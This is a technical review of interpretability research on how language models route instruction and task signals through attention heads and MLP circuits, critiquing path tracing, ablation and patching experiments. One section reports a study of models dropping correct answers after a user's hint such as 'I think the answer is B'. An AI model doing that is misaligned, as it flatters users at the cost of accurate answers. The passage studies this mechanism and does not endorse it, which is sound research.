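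OLMo-2 uses SwiGLU, a smoother activation function than ReLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) handles the same function in Llama 3.2 by fixing the nonlinear factor in each step at its current value and treating the rest as linear, which leaves the step's output unchanged.

The match is exact only for the prompt that produced the maps. With ReLU, V stays correct until a change in the input switches a neuron on or off, but with normalisation or a smooth gate, even a small change can make the map slightly wrong. The maps therefore describe how the model built its output for one prompt and can't predict what it would do with a different instruction.

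### The output as a sum of paths

If Mᵢ stands for the fixed maps at position i, covering both the MLP block and the normalisation, one layer turns the residual stream xᵢ into

Mᵢxᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(h) · Mᵢ W_O(h) W_V(h) xⱼ

The first term is what was already at position i, and the second is what each head h brings in from each position j. The map Mᵢ contains a route through the MLP block and a route around it. A layer with H heads therefore has 2(H + 1) kinds of step, or 34 in the 1B model, which has 16 heads per layer.

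Substituting each layer's expression into the next gives a sum over paths, which are chains of such steps. In one path, the content of "tall" might stay in place for six layers, move to the last token through a head in layer 6 and pass through the MLP block in layer 9. Each path multiplies a token's embedding eᵢ (its original vector) by a matrix P and contributes W_U P eᵢ to the logits, where W_U is the output layer.

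There are too many paths to examine them all, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow each head only to the token that receives most of its attention, and they keep a path only if its own contribution ranks the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. Following one token per head still leaves 34 options in each of 16 layers, or about 3 × 10²⁴ paths, so the search must also drop most of them in some other way, which the main text doesn't describe.

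The second rule is fairly strict, since OLMo-2 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and an arbitrary path would pass roughly one time in a thousand. But the rule doesn't account for the size of the contribution. A path passes if it adds 0.01 to the logit of "short" and less to every other word, but fails if it adds 3 to "short" and 3.1 to a hundred other words, even though the second path may do more to raise the logit of "short" relative to "taller".

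### Path counts by token

Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted the remaining paths from a selection of tokens and averaged the counts over 100 prompts per task. The counts were at most on the order of a thousand per token, and they generally peaked at the full stop that ends the instruction. If paths formed at random, the count should fall steadily from the first token to the last, because paths from earlier tokens have more later tokens to pass through. The researchers conclude that the full stop plays a crucial role in processing the instruction.

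A full stop could also collect many paths without holding any task information. Attention heads often give most of their weight to punctuation or to the first token when nothing else in the prompt is relevant to them, and the method follows each head only to the token with the most weight. Researchers could check this by counting paths from a full stop after an irrelevant sentence.

The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The path count peaked at the first full stop. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that the first sentence is already a complete instruction, and that the model forms a representation as soon as it has one. This is plausible, but the peak could also be due to position, since by their own baseline the earlier of two similar tokens should have more paths anyway.

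### Which heads lie on the paths

To compare circuits, the researchers recorded the percentage of the 100 prompts in which each attention head lay on a retained path from the end of the instruction. For comparatives, antonyms and animal colours, these percentages were nearly identical in layers 0 to 3 and then began to differ. The researchers infer that the early layers build the instruction vector with the same circuit for every task, and that the vector then determines which circuit the later layers use.

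The first half of this inference doesn't follow from the maps, which only trace paths that start at the full stop. Those paths can only stay there or move to later tokens. Heads that build the instruction vector have to move information into the full stop from earlier words, such as "antonym", so the maps leave them out.

The similarity in early layers is also unsurprising, because early heads respond largely to individual tokens and their neighbours. The instructions for comparatives and antonyms share most of their words and end in the same punctuation mark, and the queries are identical.

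The results for the flying task suggest that maps can differ for reasons other than the task. The pattern of head activity at the first full stop in the flying prompt was most like the pattern at the end of the animal-colours instruction, while the pattern at the final full stop was very different from both. Moving from one full stop to another within a prompt therefore seems to have changed the map more than changing the task did.

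### Overlap between settings and overlap between tasks

Some of the published overlaps compare tracing settings rather than tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues repeated the tracing while following each head to its two or three most attended tokens instead of one. They took the heads that were active in more than 10% of prompts and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the one-token and three-token settings within the same task and model. The overlap was 0.81 to 0.91 in layers 0 and 1, 0.16 to 0.22 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.19 to 0.35 in layers 14 and 15.

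These overlaps are high in the early layers and low in the later ones, as the selector claim predicts, but this shows only that the later part of the map depends heavily on how many tokens the method follows. Following more tokens adds heads to the paths, which lowers the overlap even if all the original heads remain. Going from two tokens to three made much less difference, with overlaps of 0.64 to 0.90 in the same later layers. The one-token setting, which the researchers used for the main maps, is therefore the least stable of the three.

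The appendix does include a direct comparison between the comparative and antonym tasks. These are the overlaps for paths from the end of the instruction:

| Model | Tokens followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Base | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
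| DPO | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 3 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

In every row, the two tasks share fewer heads in later layers than in the first three, which is the study's best evidence for a difference in route. But the tasks share most of their later heads once the tracing follows more than one token. In the DPO model, for example, the overlap in layers 6 to 9 rises from 0.29 to about 0.7. Changing the setting also alters the later heads more than changing the task does, although the layer groups aren't quite the same.

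The lowest overlap values may be based on very few heads. The DPO model's unrounded overlap of 0.286 is what two shared heads out of seven would give, and three out of seven would give 0.43. The cut-off can also exaggerate small differences. If it is 10% here as well, a head active in 11% of antonym prompts and 9% of comparative prompts counts as a difference between the circuits, though its activity is nearly the same in both.

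In the last layers, the overlap barely depends on where the paths start. With two tokens per head, it is 0.577 in the base model whether the paths start at the token before the full stop, the full stop itself or the token after it. In the DPO model, the figures are 0.826, 0.826 and 0.846, respectively. This makes sense if most paths have reached the last token of the prompt by these layers and pass through the same heads there. The model may well use somewhat different late heads for the two tasks, but nothing links that difference to the full stop in particular.

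The early layers better support singling out the full stop. With one token per head, the overlap between the two tasks' paths in layers 0 to 2 is 0.76 to 0.95 at the full stop, at most 0.38 at the token before it and at most 0.71 at the token after it. The token before the full stop differs between the two instructions, which could explain the lower overlap there. That explanation works less well for the token after it, because the text after the instruction is the same for both tasks. But high overlap means the paths are alike for both tasks, so it isn't evidence that the full stop selects between them.

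### Missing baselines

An overlap of 0.7 between two tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how much two traces of the same task would overlap. Researchers could measure this by splitting the 100 antonym prompts into two halves, tracing each half, and comparing the results. A value of 0.7 between tasks would be informative if the halves overlapped by 0.95, but would mean little if they overlapped by 0.75. Bigoulaeva and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for each head's activity and tested its variation against random noise, but neither analysis shows whether two tasks differ more than two samples of one task do.

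Two sets of heads can also overlap by chance. If each task activated a random half of the heads, the two sets would share a quarter of all heads and together cover three quarters, for an overlap of 0.33. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that checking for such effects can change a conclusion. They trained small transformers to predict steps in formal proofs and compared circuits from different versions of the model. The top ten heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less when the researchers broke ties at random. For groups of connections, the overlap was sometimes close to a random baseline.

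Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced paths with only one wording per task, although they had 200 rephrasings of each instruction. The difference between the paths for "state its antonym" and "state its comparative form" could therefore come partly from the words. If the paths for two wordings of the antonym instruction overlapped by only 0.7, wording alone could explain the difference between antonyms and comparatives. Wordings could be compared in the way Yang and colleagues compared instructions with examples, which included patching the shared heads to check them.

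### What a path from the full stop contains

Even a reliable difference between tasks would be hard to attribute to the instruction vector, because a path from the full stop in the formula W_U P eᵢ starts with the full stop's embedding, which is the same for every instruction. The instruction vector also includes what heads have copied to the full stop from other words.

Suppose a head copies the word "antonym" into the full stop, and a later head reads the result. The residual stream at the full stop is then

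e(full stop) + C · e(antonym)

where C stands for the first head's copying step. If B is the rest of the route to the answer, the method splits the contribution into B · e(full stop) and BC · e(antonym). The second part transmits the instruction, but the method counts it as a path from "antonym". The first part is the one it counts for the full stop. Starting the decomposition from the residual stream at the full stop, after a chosen layer, would give a better measure of what the instruction vector transmits.

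The instruction can still influence a path from the full stop, because it affects the fixed maps and the attention weights along the way. But the method hides those influences. A task representation can change a route by redirecting a head's attention or by switching neurons on, and the method treats both as fixed numbers inside P. If the state at the full stop makes a head at the last token attend to "tall", the method shows a path from "tall" to the answer that leaves out the full stop, even though the full stop caused it. Tracing the signals behind each attention score, as some methods for single prompts do, would recover part of this influence.

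Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that the contributions of their paths are additive even if the effects of instruction vectors are not. This is true by construction for a single prompt. But changing the instruction also changes D, the normalisation and the attention weights, and therefore the whole set of matrices. The interactions that motivated the method are now in the coefficients.

### Attention patterns without interventions

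Since the tracing doesn't change anything in the model, it can't show whether the heads on the retained paths are necessary for the answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selects heads by their attention patterns in models of about the same size, then ablates them to test whether the task depends on them, for twelve combinations of task and model. Some of the heads support the task, but others only correlate with it, have no measurable effect or interfere with it.

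That study also gives a reason not to generalise from the 1B models. In one of its tasks, the model must name the person who receives something, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small relies mainly on heads that copy the name, Pythia 1B on heads that attend to the previous token, and OLMo 1B on heads that suppress the repeated name. All three 1B-class models in the comparison almost always prefer the right name, so models can perform well without sharing a circuit. Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced only 1B models because of memory limits, and acknowledge that larger models may show more elaborate patterns.

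### Whether selection requires instruction tuning

Bigoulaeva and colleagues claim that base models can form instruction vectors, but that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for those vectors to select circuits. If so, the base model should use about the same later heads for both tasks. The table supports this only in part. In layers 6 to 9, the overlap is higher in the base model than in either post-trained version at every setting, and it reaches 1.00 with three tokens per head. In layers 10 to 15, however, the base model's overlap is 0.58 with two tokens per head, lower than the post-trained models' 0.75 and 0.83, so by the researchers' measure its late heads also differ between tasks.

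The data better fit the weaker claim that post-training may increase the difference between tasks in the middle layers, or move it there from later ones. But nobody has compared the three versions on enough tasks and wordings to know whether this holds beyond one pair of adjective tasks.

Comparisons between base and post-trained models can also mislead if the prompt suits only one of them. This happened in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which studied why models abandon correct answers after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In chat format, post-training seemed to make four models more susceptible to such hints. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

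Gupta and colleagues then used interventions to test the role of post-training. In three post-trained models, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a post-trained model hardly changed its susceptibility to hints. They conclude that the heads that respond to hints already exist before post-training, and that post-training changes when and how strongly the model uses them. This shows that a model can acquire a routing mechanism in pretraining and that a difference between base and post-trained models may be one of degree. It doesn't refute the claim about instruction vectors, because following a hint is a different behaviour from following an instruction.

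Gupta and colleagues also swapped attention patterns between successive versions of a model, including OLMo-2-7B. In six middle layers, they ran the version from before the final stage of reinforcement learning with the attention patterns of the version after it, and vice versa. The swap moved each version's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In a second model, Tulu-3-8B, some random sets of layers at first worked just as well, which seemed to undermine the result, but those sets included a layer with an important head of the circuit. When they excluded such layers, all 20 new random sets for each model moved susceptibility by less than 30% of the difference. Unlike a map of head activity, an attention swap shows that a difference in attention affects behaviour.

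### Swapping the state and tracing again

To show that the instruction vector selects the later route, researchers would have to change that vector alone and see whether the route changes. They could start with two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the word that names the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls such prompts twins. Because twins line up token for token, a researcher can patch any activation from one into the other.

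With "tall" as the query in both, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Trace the later heads on the comparative prompt and on the antonym prompt.
2. Run the comparative prompt again, but replace the states at the end of the instruction with those from the antonym prompt, at every layer.
3. Stop later tokens from attending to the other words of the instruction, in all the runs, so that they can't read "comparative" directly.
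4. Recalculate the linear maps on the altered run and trace the later heads again.

If the vector selects a circuit, swapping it should change the answer from "taller" to "short" and the later heads from the comparative set to the antonym set. Suppose those two sets originally overlap by 0.4, and the sets found from two halves of the antonym data overlap by 0.9. If the heads used after the swap overlapped by 0.85 with the antonym set and 0.45 with the comparative set, that would be strong evidence that the vector determines the route. If the answer changed but the heads stayed the same, a shared circuit with a variable parameter would be the better explanation, at least at the scale of heads.

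The new heads might still be a side effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes how to check this by holding a component at its original value while changing something earlier in the network. Here, researchers could insert the antonym states but keep the later attention patterns from the comparative run. If the model then answered "taller" again, the effect of the antonym states would depend on the new attention patterns. If it still answered "short", rerouting through attention would be unnecessary, as it largely was for the refusal vector that Cheng and colleagues studied. Keeping the gates in the MLP blocks fixed as well would test for selection among neurons, which head maps can't detect.

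Two controls would address most of the remaining doubts. Swapping states between two wordings of the antonym instruction should leave both the answer and the route nearly unchanged. A random change of the same size should not produce the antonym route, because if it did, any large disturbance might produce it.

The experiment can work only if the swap changes the answer. The patches in the previous section had only small effects, but a complete swap between twins, which covers every layer and needs no filler, may have a larger one. If it doesn't, the end of the instruction contains too little of the task information to select a circuit by itself, and researchers would have to swap the states at other tokens too.

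## Removing later components and changing the requested output

Swapping a task state and then tracing the route again would test the selector claim directly. In some studies from 2026, researchers came close to this test by intervening on the components that come after a task signal, or by changing the type of output the prompt asks for while leaving the rest of the query unchanged.

### A vector that depends on later heads

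Wessel used prompts in which every example consists of three words and follows one of two rules. Under ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "dog, lamp, dog". Under ABB, it repeats the second, as in "dog, lamp, lamp". The words are arbitrary and differ between examples, so the model can't rely on what it knows about them. With ten examples, Gemma 2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, completes 99% of ABA patterns correctly. Without examples, a prompt such as "cup, road," doesn't show which rule applies, and the model follows ABA only 1% of the time.

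Earlier research had found a three-stage circuit for this task. Abstraction heads turn the words in the examples into variables, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads fetch the word that the variable stands for. Wessel built a function vector for each rule from the outputs of 29 heads and added it at the last token of prompts without examples. Wessel then repeated the runs, setting the outputs of either the seven induction heads or the nine retrieval heads to zero at that token.

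| Intervention | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same size | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector works well only if the retrieval heads are intact, so it doesn't produce the answer by itself. It also can't work by raising the scores of particular words, because the right word is different in every prompt. The best explanation is that it supplies the rule to existing heads, which then find the word. Ablating the induction heads did much less harm, so the vector seems to replace most of what those heads normally contribute.

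Wessel didn't ablate random heads for comparison, so general damage could have caused part of the drop. However, ablating seven induction heads left ABB accuracy unchanged, so removing a few heads at that token isn't always harmful. The size of the vector is a greater concern, because Wessel multiplied it by 25, and without this scaling it raised ABA accuracy to only 2%. Like the oversized vectors that Shih and colleagues studied, the scaled vector might put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

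Wessel's patching experiments avoid this problem because they copy head outputs at their natural size. They take the outputs from a prompt with ten examples and insert them into a prompt containing only its last two words. Copying from the induction and retrieval heads raised accuracy to 56% on ABA and 73% on ABB, while copying from random heads had almost no effect. With the same target, "cup, road,", outputs from an ABA prompt made the model favour "cup", and outputs from an ABB prompt made it favour "road".

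Part of this gain may come from copying the answer, since the retrieval heads in the source prompt have already retrieved it. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, copying only the retrieval heads worked better than copying only the induction heads. A cleaner test copies only the induction heads, from a source prompt that follows the same rule but uses entirely different words. This raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 23% in Gemma and from 2.5% to 38.5% in Llama, but only from 0% to 1% in Qwen. In Gemma and Llama, the induction heads must therefore transmit some information about the rule that doesn't depend on the specific words.

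### One circuit with a parameter, or two circuits

These results are good evidence that a task signal can feed an existing circuit, but they don't show that the signal selects between circuits. Ablating the nine retrieval heads harmed performance on both rules, and the simplest explanation is that ABA and ABB share those heads. The vector would then only determine which of the two words the heads fetch, as in the account where a shared circuit takes a parameter.

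Two separate circuits could still produce the same results. Wessel ranked the heads by their average effect over both rules and ablated all nine together. If five were used only for ABA and four only for ABB, removing all nine would still harm both rules. Ablating the heads one at a time and measuring each rule separately would distinguish a shared circuit from two separate ones.

Ablating the induction heads did some selective damage. It lowered accuracy on ABA by 21 percentage points and did not lower it on ABB. But the two runs used different vectors, and the ABB vector may substitute for those heads more completely. To support the claim that the vectors select circuits, researchers would also need to find heads whose removal lowers accuracy on ABB but not on ABA.

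Whether rerouting through attention scores looks like parameter passing or selection also depends on what researchers count as a connection. A retrieval head could follow either rule by changing where it attends, reading from "cup" under ABA and from "road" under ABB. A diagram that lists only heads and MLP blocks would show one circuit for both rules, but one that separates token positions would show two, because the information takes a different path to the last token under each rule.

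Other results from the same study favour the view that the task signal strengthens a circuit already in use. As the number of examples increased from one to ten, Gemma's ABA accuracy rose from 17% to 99%, and the causal effects of individual heads grew by up to eight times. The leading induction and retrieval heads stayed mostly the same.

The top-ranked induction head and retrieval head also ranked first on a different task, in which the model completes letter patterns such as "a b c → a b d". The abstraction heads, which come earlier in the model, mostly differed. This is the opposite of what Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose, which is that tasks share early components and diverge later. The comparison covers one model and ranks the heads without ablating them.

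A shared head can also change its role between tasks. Wang found one that suppressed the right answer in two rule-following tasks. But ablating it lowered the right answer's logit on antonyms and made little difference on capital cities. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* distinguishes two ways this kind of change could happen. The head could respond to different facts, or its output could affect later components differently. Either would change how the model uses the head without changing which components are in the circuit.

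### The same judgement as a rating or a yes/no answer

ABA and ABB require the same type of output. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the type of output changes, using models that grade text. These models can give contradictory answers when the format changes. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

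The study tests five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on five kinds of judgement: grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, similarity of meaning, the helpfulness of a response and the positivity of a review. For each kind, the models judge the same text under two prompts, one for a rating from 1 to 5 and the other for a category, usually yes or no.

To trace a circuit, the researchers compared pairs of texts with opposite verdicts, such as a correct and an incorrect sentence, with the same instruction. For each connection, they used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if they copied its signal from one text to the other, and kept the connections with the largest effects. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and judgement, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Restoring random connections recovered almost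 none of it.

Both texts in a pair follow the same instruction, so the method finds components that process the text rather than those that read the instruction. These are the components a selector would have to change. Feldhus and colleagues then compared the circuits for the two formats. They call the part that appears in both circuits the "Latent Evaluator" and believe it computes the judgement. The parts that appear in only one circuit are format-specific branches, which they believe turn the judgement into a digit or a word.

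They place the core in the middle and late layers and most of the branching at the end. For similarity judgements, the rating and yes/no circuits overlap through the middle layers about as much as the rating circuits for different judgements do, but in the final layers they overlap less than the rating circuits for any two judgements. The states in the late-middle layers also point towards similar words in both formats, such as "confirm" and "identical", before they diverge towards digits or category labels.

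In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, the attention heads fit the pattern less well than the connections as a whole, which start with a shared core and then branch by format. Of the 17 heads, 3 are common to both formats, and all three are in the last three layers. Nearly all the format-specific heads come earlier, some as early as layer 6.

Two circuits must also differ near the end if one produces scores for the digits 1 to 5 and the other produces scores for "Yes" and "No". This would be true even if the instruction only favoured certain answer words, so differences before the final layers are better evidence that the instruction selects a circuit.

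### Ablating the shared core

To check whether the core is specialised for judging, Feldhus and colleagues set the output of all its heads and MLP blocks to zero and tested the models on factual questions. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP blocks from outside the core, in three trials. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge:

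| Model | Intact | Core ablated | Random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In Gemma-3-12B, ablating the core did far more harm than the random ablation, so factual questions also seem to depend on the core. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the core is a specialised subsystem in the other models, because ablating it did less harm than the random ablation on nearly all the factual tests.

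The control makes this criterion too easy to satisfy. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the random ablation reduced accuracy to about chance level for four options, while ablating the core still reduced it by about 30 points. The random components could come from any depth, and removing an early MLP block may do more damage than removing a late one, regardless of what the late block does. Random components from the same layers as the core would make a fairer comparison. In Qwen2.5-14B, the random result had a standard deviation of 31 points across trials, so three trials were too few. In Gemma-3-27B, neither ablation had a clear effect.

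The evidence that the judgement itself depends on the core comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the signals on the core's connections, one after another, with signals from the text with the opposite verdict. Judgements held up at first and then collapsed, in some cases after a single replacement, which shows that those connections transmit the verdict. Because this intervention differs from setting whole components to zero, the damage to judgements and the damage to factual knowledge aren't directly comparable.

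The branches matter more to the selector claim than the core does. Feldhus and colleagues ablated only the core, so they didn't test whether removing a branch causes selective damage. The evidence for the division into branches therefore comes from the tracing and the transfer experiments.

### Moving a verdict between formats

In the main transfer experiment, the researchers saved the core's activations from a rating prompt with a high-rated text. They then inserted these activations while the model processed a yes/no prompt with a text it would normally reject. If the core holds a verdict that both formats can use, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes".

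In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed in at least 99% of cases for four of the five judgements and in 66% for reviews. The model never answered "5", although the inserted activations came from a prompt that asked for a number. The core apparently supplied the verdict, and the receiving prompt determined its form. This resembles parameter passing at the point where the verdict enters the branch, and the instruction could still have selected the branch.

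Most of the other models didn't behave this way. Across the 24 combinations tested, the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only seven, five of which were in Qwen2.5-7B. In 11 combinations, it changed fewer than a tenth. Feldhus and colleagues think that the branches in these models respond less to the verdict, especially where three labels compete, but they acknowledge that the core's activations could also depend on the format. The successful cases would be more convincing with a control that inserted activations from a low-rated text, which should leave the answer at "No".

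Transfers in the other direction mostly failed. In all but two combinations, fewer than 7% of low ratings rose to 4 or 5 when the researchers inserted activations from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the forward transfer for grammar had always worked, the reverse transfer lowered the average rating from 2.29 to 1.65. Feldhus and colleagues had predicted that ratings would seldom change, because five digits compete for the answer. But that competition doesn't explain why activations from a "Yes" would lower a rating.

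A steering experiment raises a similar doubt about the shared core. The researchers took the average difference between high-rated and low-rated texts in the core and added it to prompts for another judgement. When Qwen2.5-7B rated whether one sentence follows from another, a vector from grammar ratings raised its average rating from 2.75 to 4.94. But a vector from yes/no similarity prompts lowered that model's similarity ratings from 2.86 to 2.08, and it had no clear upward effect in most of the other models.

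Feldhus and colleagues take this failure as support for separate branches. But the rating branch was the same in both tests, and it responded well to vectors from rating prompts. The simpler explanation is that the core represents the verdict differently in the two formats. If so, both circuits use the same core components, but the signal inside them already depends on the requested output.

### Rewording as a control

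Instructions that request different outputs also use different words, so the wording alone could explain a change in the circuit. This applies to the antonym and comparative instructions that Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared. The right control is to reword an instruction without changing the requested output, because if instruction vectors select circuits, only a change of task should change the circuit much.

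Suppose circuits from two halves of the same data overlap by 0.75. If circuits for two wordings overlap by 0.70 and circuits for two requested outputs overlap by 0.40, changing the output affects the circuit much more than changing the wording does. If those overlaps are instead 0.45 and 0.40, most of the difference between the circuits for the two outputs could come from the wording.

Feldhus and colleagues provide part of this control. They changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5", and reworded the prompts for two other judgements in similar ways. A more drastic version also renamed the prompt's labels, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" and "Premise:" to "Statement A:".

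The researchers' main example is Qwen2.5-7B judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they kept the 200 strongest connections, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random connections by less than 5%. Renaming the labels reduced the overlap to 52.4%. The researchers conclude that rewording an instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

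The wider results are less reassuring. These are the overlaps for the 100 strongest connections, the setting for which they also published split-half results:

| Model and judgement | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
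| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

In four of the six rows, rewording changed the circuit more than splitting the data did. The comparison also understates the effect of rewording. The two halves contain different texts, and each has fewer texts than the full set, which makes its circuit noisier. The original and reworded circuits apparently come from the same texts, so if wording had no effect, they should overlap more than the circuits from the two halves do. A stricter test would trace the original wording on one half and the new wording on the other, then compare their overlap with the overlap between the two halves in the original wording.

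New labels reduce the overlap even more. Circuits for different judgements in the same rating format overlap by about 24–49%, and most of the figures in the last column are in or just above that range. By this measure, calling a sentence "Input" instead of "Sentence" and rephrasing the question can change a circuit nearly as much as switching to another judgement. The components are more stable than the connections between them. With the 200 strongest connections, the original and reworded circuits share 62–86% of their components, compared with 55–63% when the prompt has new labels.

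There is no figure for the overlap between the rating and yes/no circuits in the same units as the figures for reworded prompts. The closest figures cover only attention heads in Gemma-3-12B, where the two formats share 3 of 17 heads for grammar (18%) and 10 of 25 for similarity (40%). These overlaps are lower than the component overlaps for reworded prompts, as expected under the selector claim. But the figures for reworded prompts also include MLP blocks, which circuits may be more likely to share. The grammar and similarity prompts would suit a comparison in the same units, because their rating and yes/no versions differ mainly in the final question. The prompts about whether one sentence follows from another are less suitable, because their two versions also arrange the sentences differently.

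The lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues identified show a similar pattern. Instructions and examples share most of these heads. Similar tasks, such as retrieving two kinds of fact, also share many of them, while unrelated tasks such as translation often use a different set. We would expect this from a signal that depends on the task more than on its wording. However, these heads help to represent the task and aren't necessarily part of the route that the representation selects.

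### Copying weights instead of activations

Patching an activation shows that a component matters, but not whether it produced the information or only passed it on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, distinguished these cases by copying weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base version. If a head only relays a signal from earlier layers, copying its activation also copies the signal, but copying its weights does not, because the base model's earlier layers still don't produce it.

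They studied six output requirements, including writing everything in capitals, avoiding commas and adding a title. For each one, they averaged the difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction, which gave a task vector v. They then scored each component c by how far its weights moved the base model towards that vector:

effect(c) = [s(base with c's tuned weights) − s(base)] / [s(tuned) − s(base)]

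where s is the similarity between the model's state and v, and the result is an average over prompts. If s is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one component's weights, the effect is 0.25.

The main analysis uses Llama-3.2-3B and the capitals task. Activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early MLP blocks. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Another group of neurons, located after the layer where the task vector works best, was necessary for the behaviour and could restore much of it.

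Sun and colleagues describe this as a sequence in which early neurons ("source carriers") supply the task signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later neurons ("execution circuits") carry out the instruction. The middle heads attend more to the instruction than they do in the base model. When the researchers traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads, about 35% on average matched those that weight patching had found. Some of this agreement is expected, because both rankings favour neurons whose weights changed in useful directions during post-training.

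"Routing" has a narrower meaning here than in the selector claim. The middle heads move information from the instruction into the task state, whereas a selector acts on later components. The execution neurons are the place to look for selection, but the study does not rule out a simpler explanation. Many of these neurons promote recognisable output tokens, so for a requirement such as capitals, they might mainly change the scores for the next word.

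The most important heads and neurons overlap only to a limited extent between the six tasks. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 most important early neurons for one task, that task usually improved most, although others improved too. The early stage is therefore partly task-specific, which fits poorly with the proposal by Bigoulaeva and colleagues that models build every instruction vector with the same early circuit. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced attention heads, while this result concerns MLP neurons.

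The six tasks are also a favourable sample, because Sun and colleagues chose tasks where a single vector could reliably restore the behaviour. They excluded other requirements from the same benchmark because the vectors for those were too weak. Instructions without a compact representation might follow a different sequence.

The cross-task test covers only neurons that help form the task signal. Selective damage among the execution neurons would be more direct evidence about selection. For example, ablating the late neurons for capitals might disrupt the effect of the vector for capitals but not the one for avoiding commas, while ablating the late neurons for avoiding commas might do the reverse.

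## Comparing circuits across versions of the same task

Feldhus and colleagues concluded that rewording a judging prompt changes its circuit about as much as resampling the data does, unless the prompt's labels change too. Two other studies from 2026 examined this kind of variation across many more prompts, and both concluded that a model can use different circuits for the same task when the prompts are worded or arranged differently. That would be a problem for any account in which a task representation always selects the same circuit. How serious the problem is depends on how researchers extract and compare the circuits.

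### Scoring connections and averaging the scores

Most automated searches for circuits start from pairs of prompts. For name identification, one prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a new name, so the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. The most direct way to score a connection is to replace its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt, but this takes a separate run for every connection. GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) has 32,491 connections, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million.

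Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. For a connection e and a prompt pair x, the score is

s(e; x) = (a − a′) · g

where a and a′ are the signals on the connection for the original and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference rises as the signal changes. If the signal changes by 2 units and each unit adds 0.3 to the logit difference, the connection scores 0.6. The whole model needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes a lot between the two prompts, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over a series of inputs that lie between them.

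Researchers then average each connection's score over all the prompt pairs in a dataset and keep the highest-ranked connections as the circuit. This works well if the model processes every prompt in the same way, because averaging removes effects specific to single prompts. But suppose the model uses connection A on half the prompts and connection B on the other half. If each scores 1 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere, both average 0.5 and rank above a connection that scores 0.2 on every prompt. The circuit then contains both A and B, although the model never uses both on the same prompt. A connection that scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest averages 0 and is left out, even though it affects every answer.

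### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

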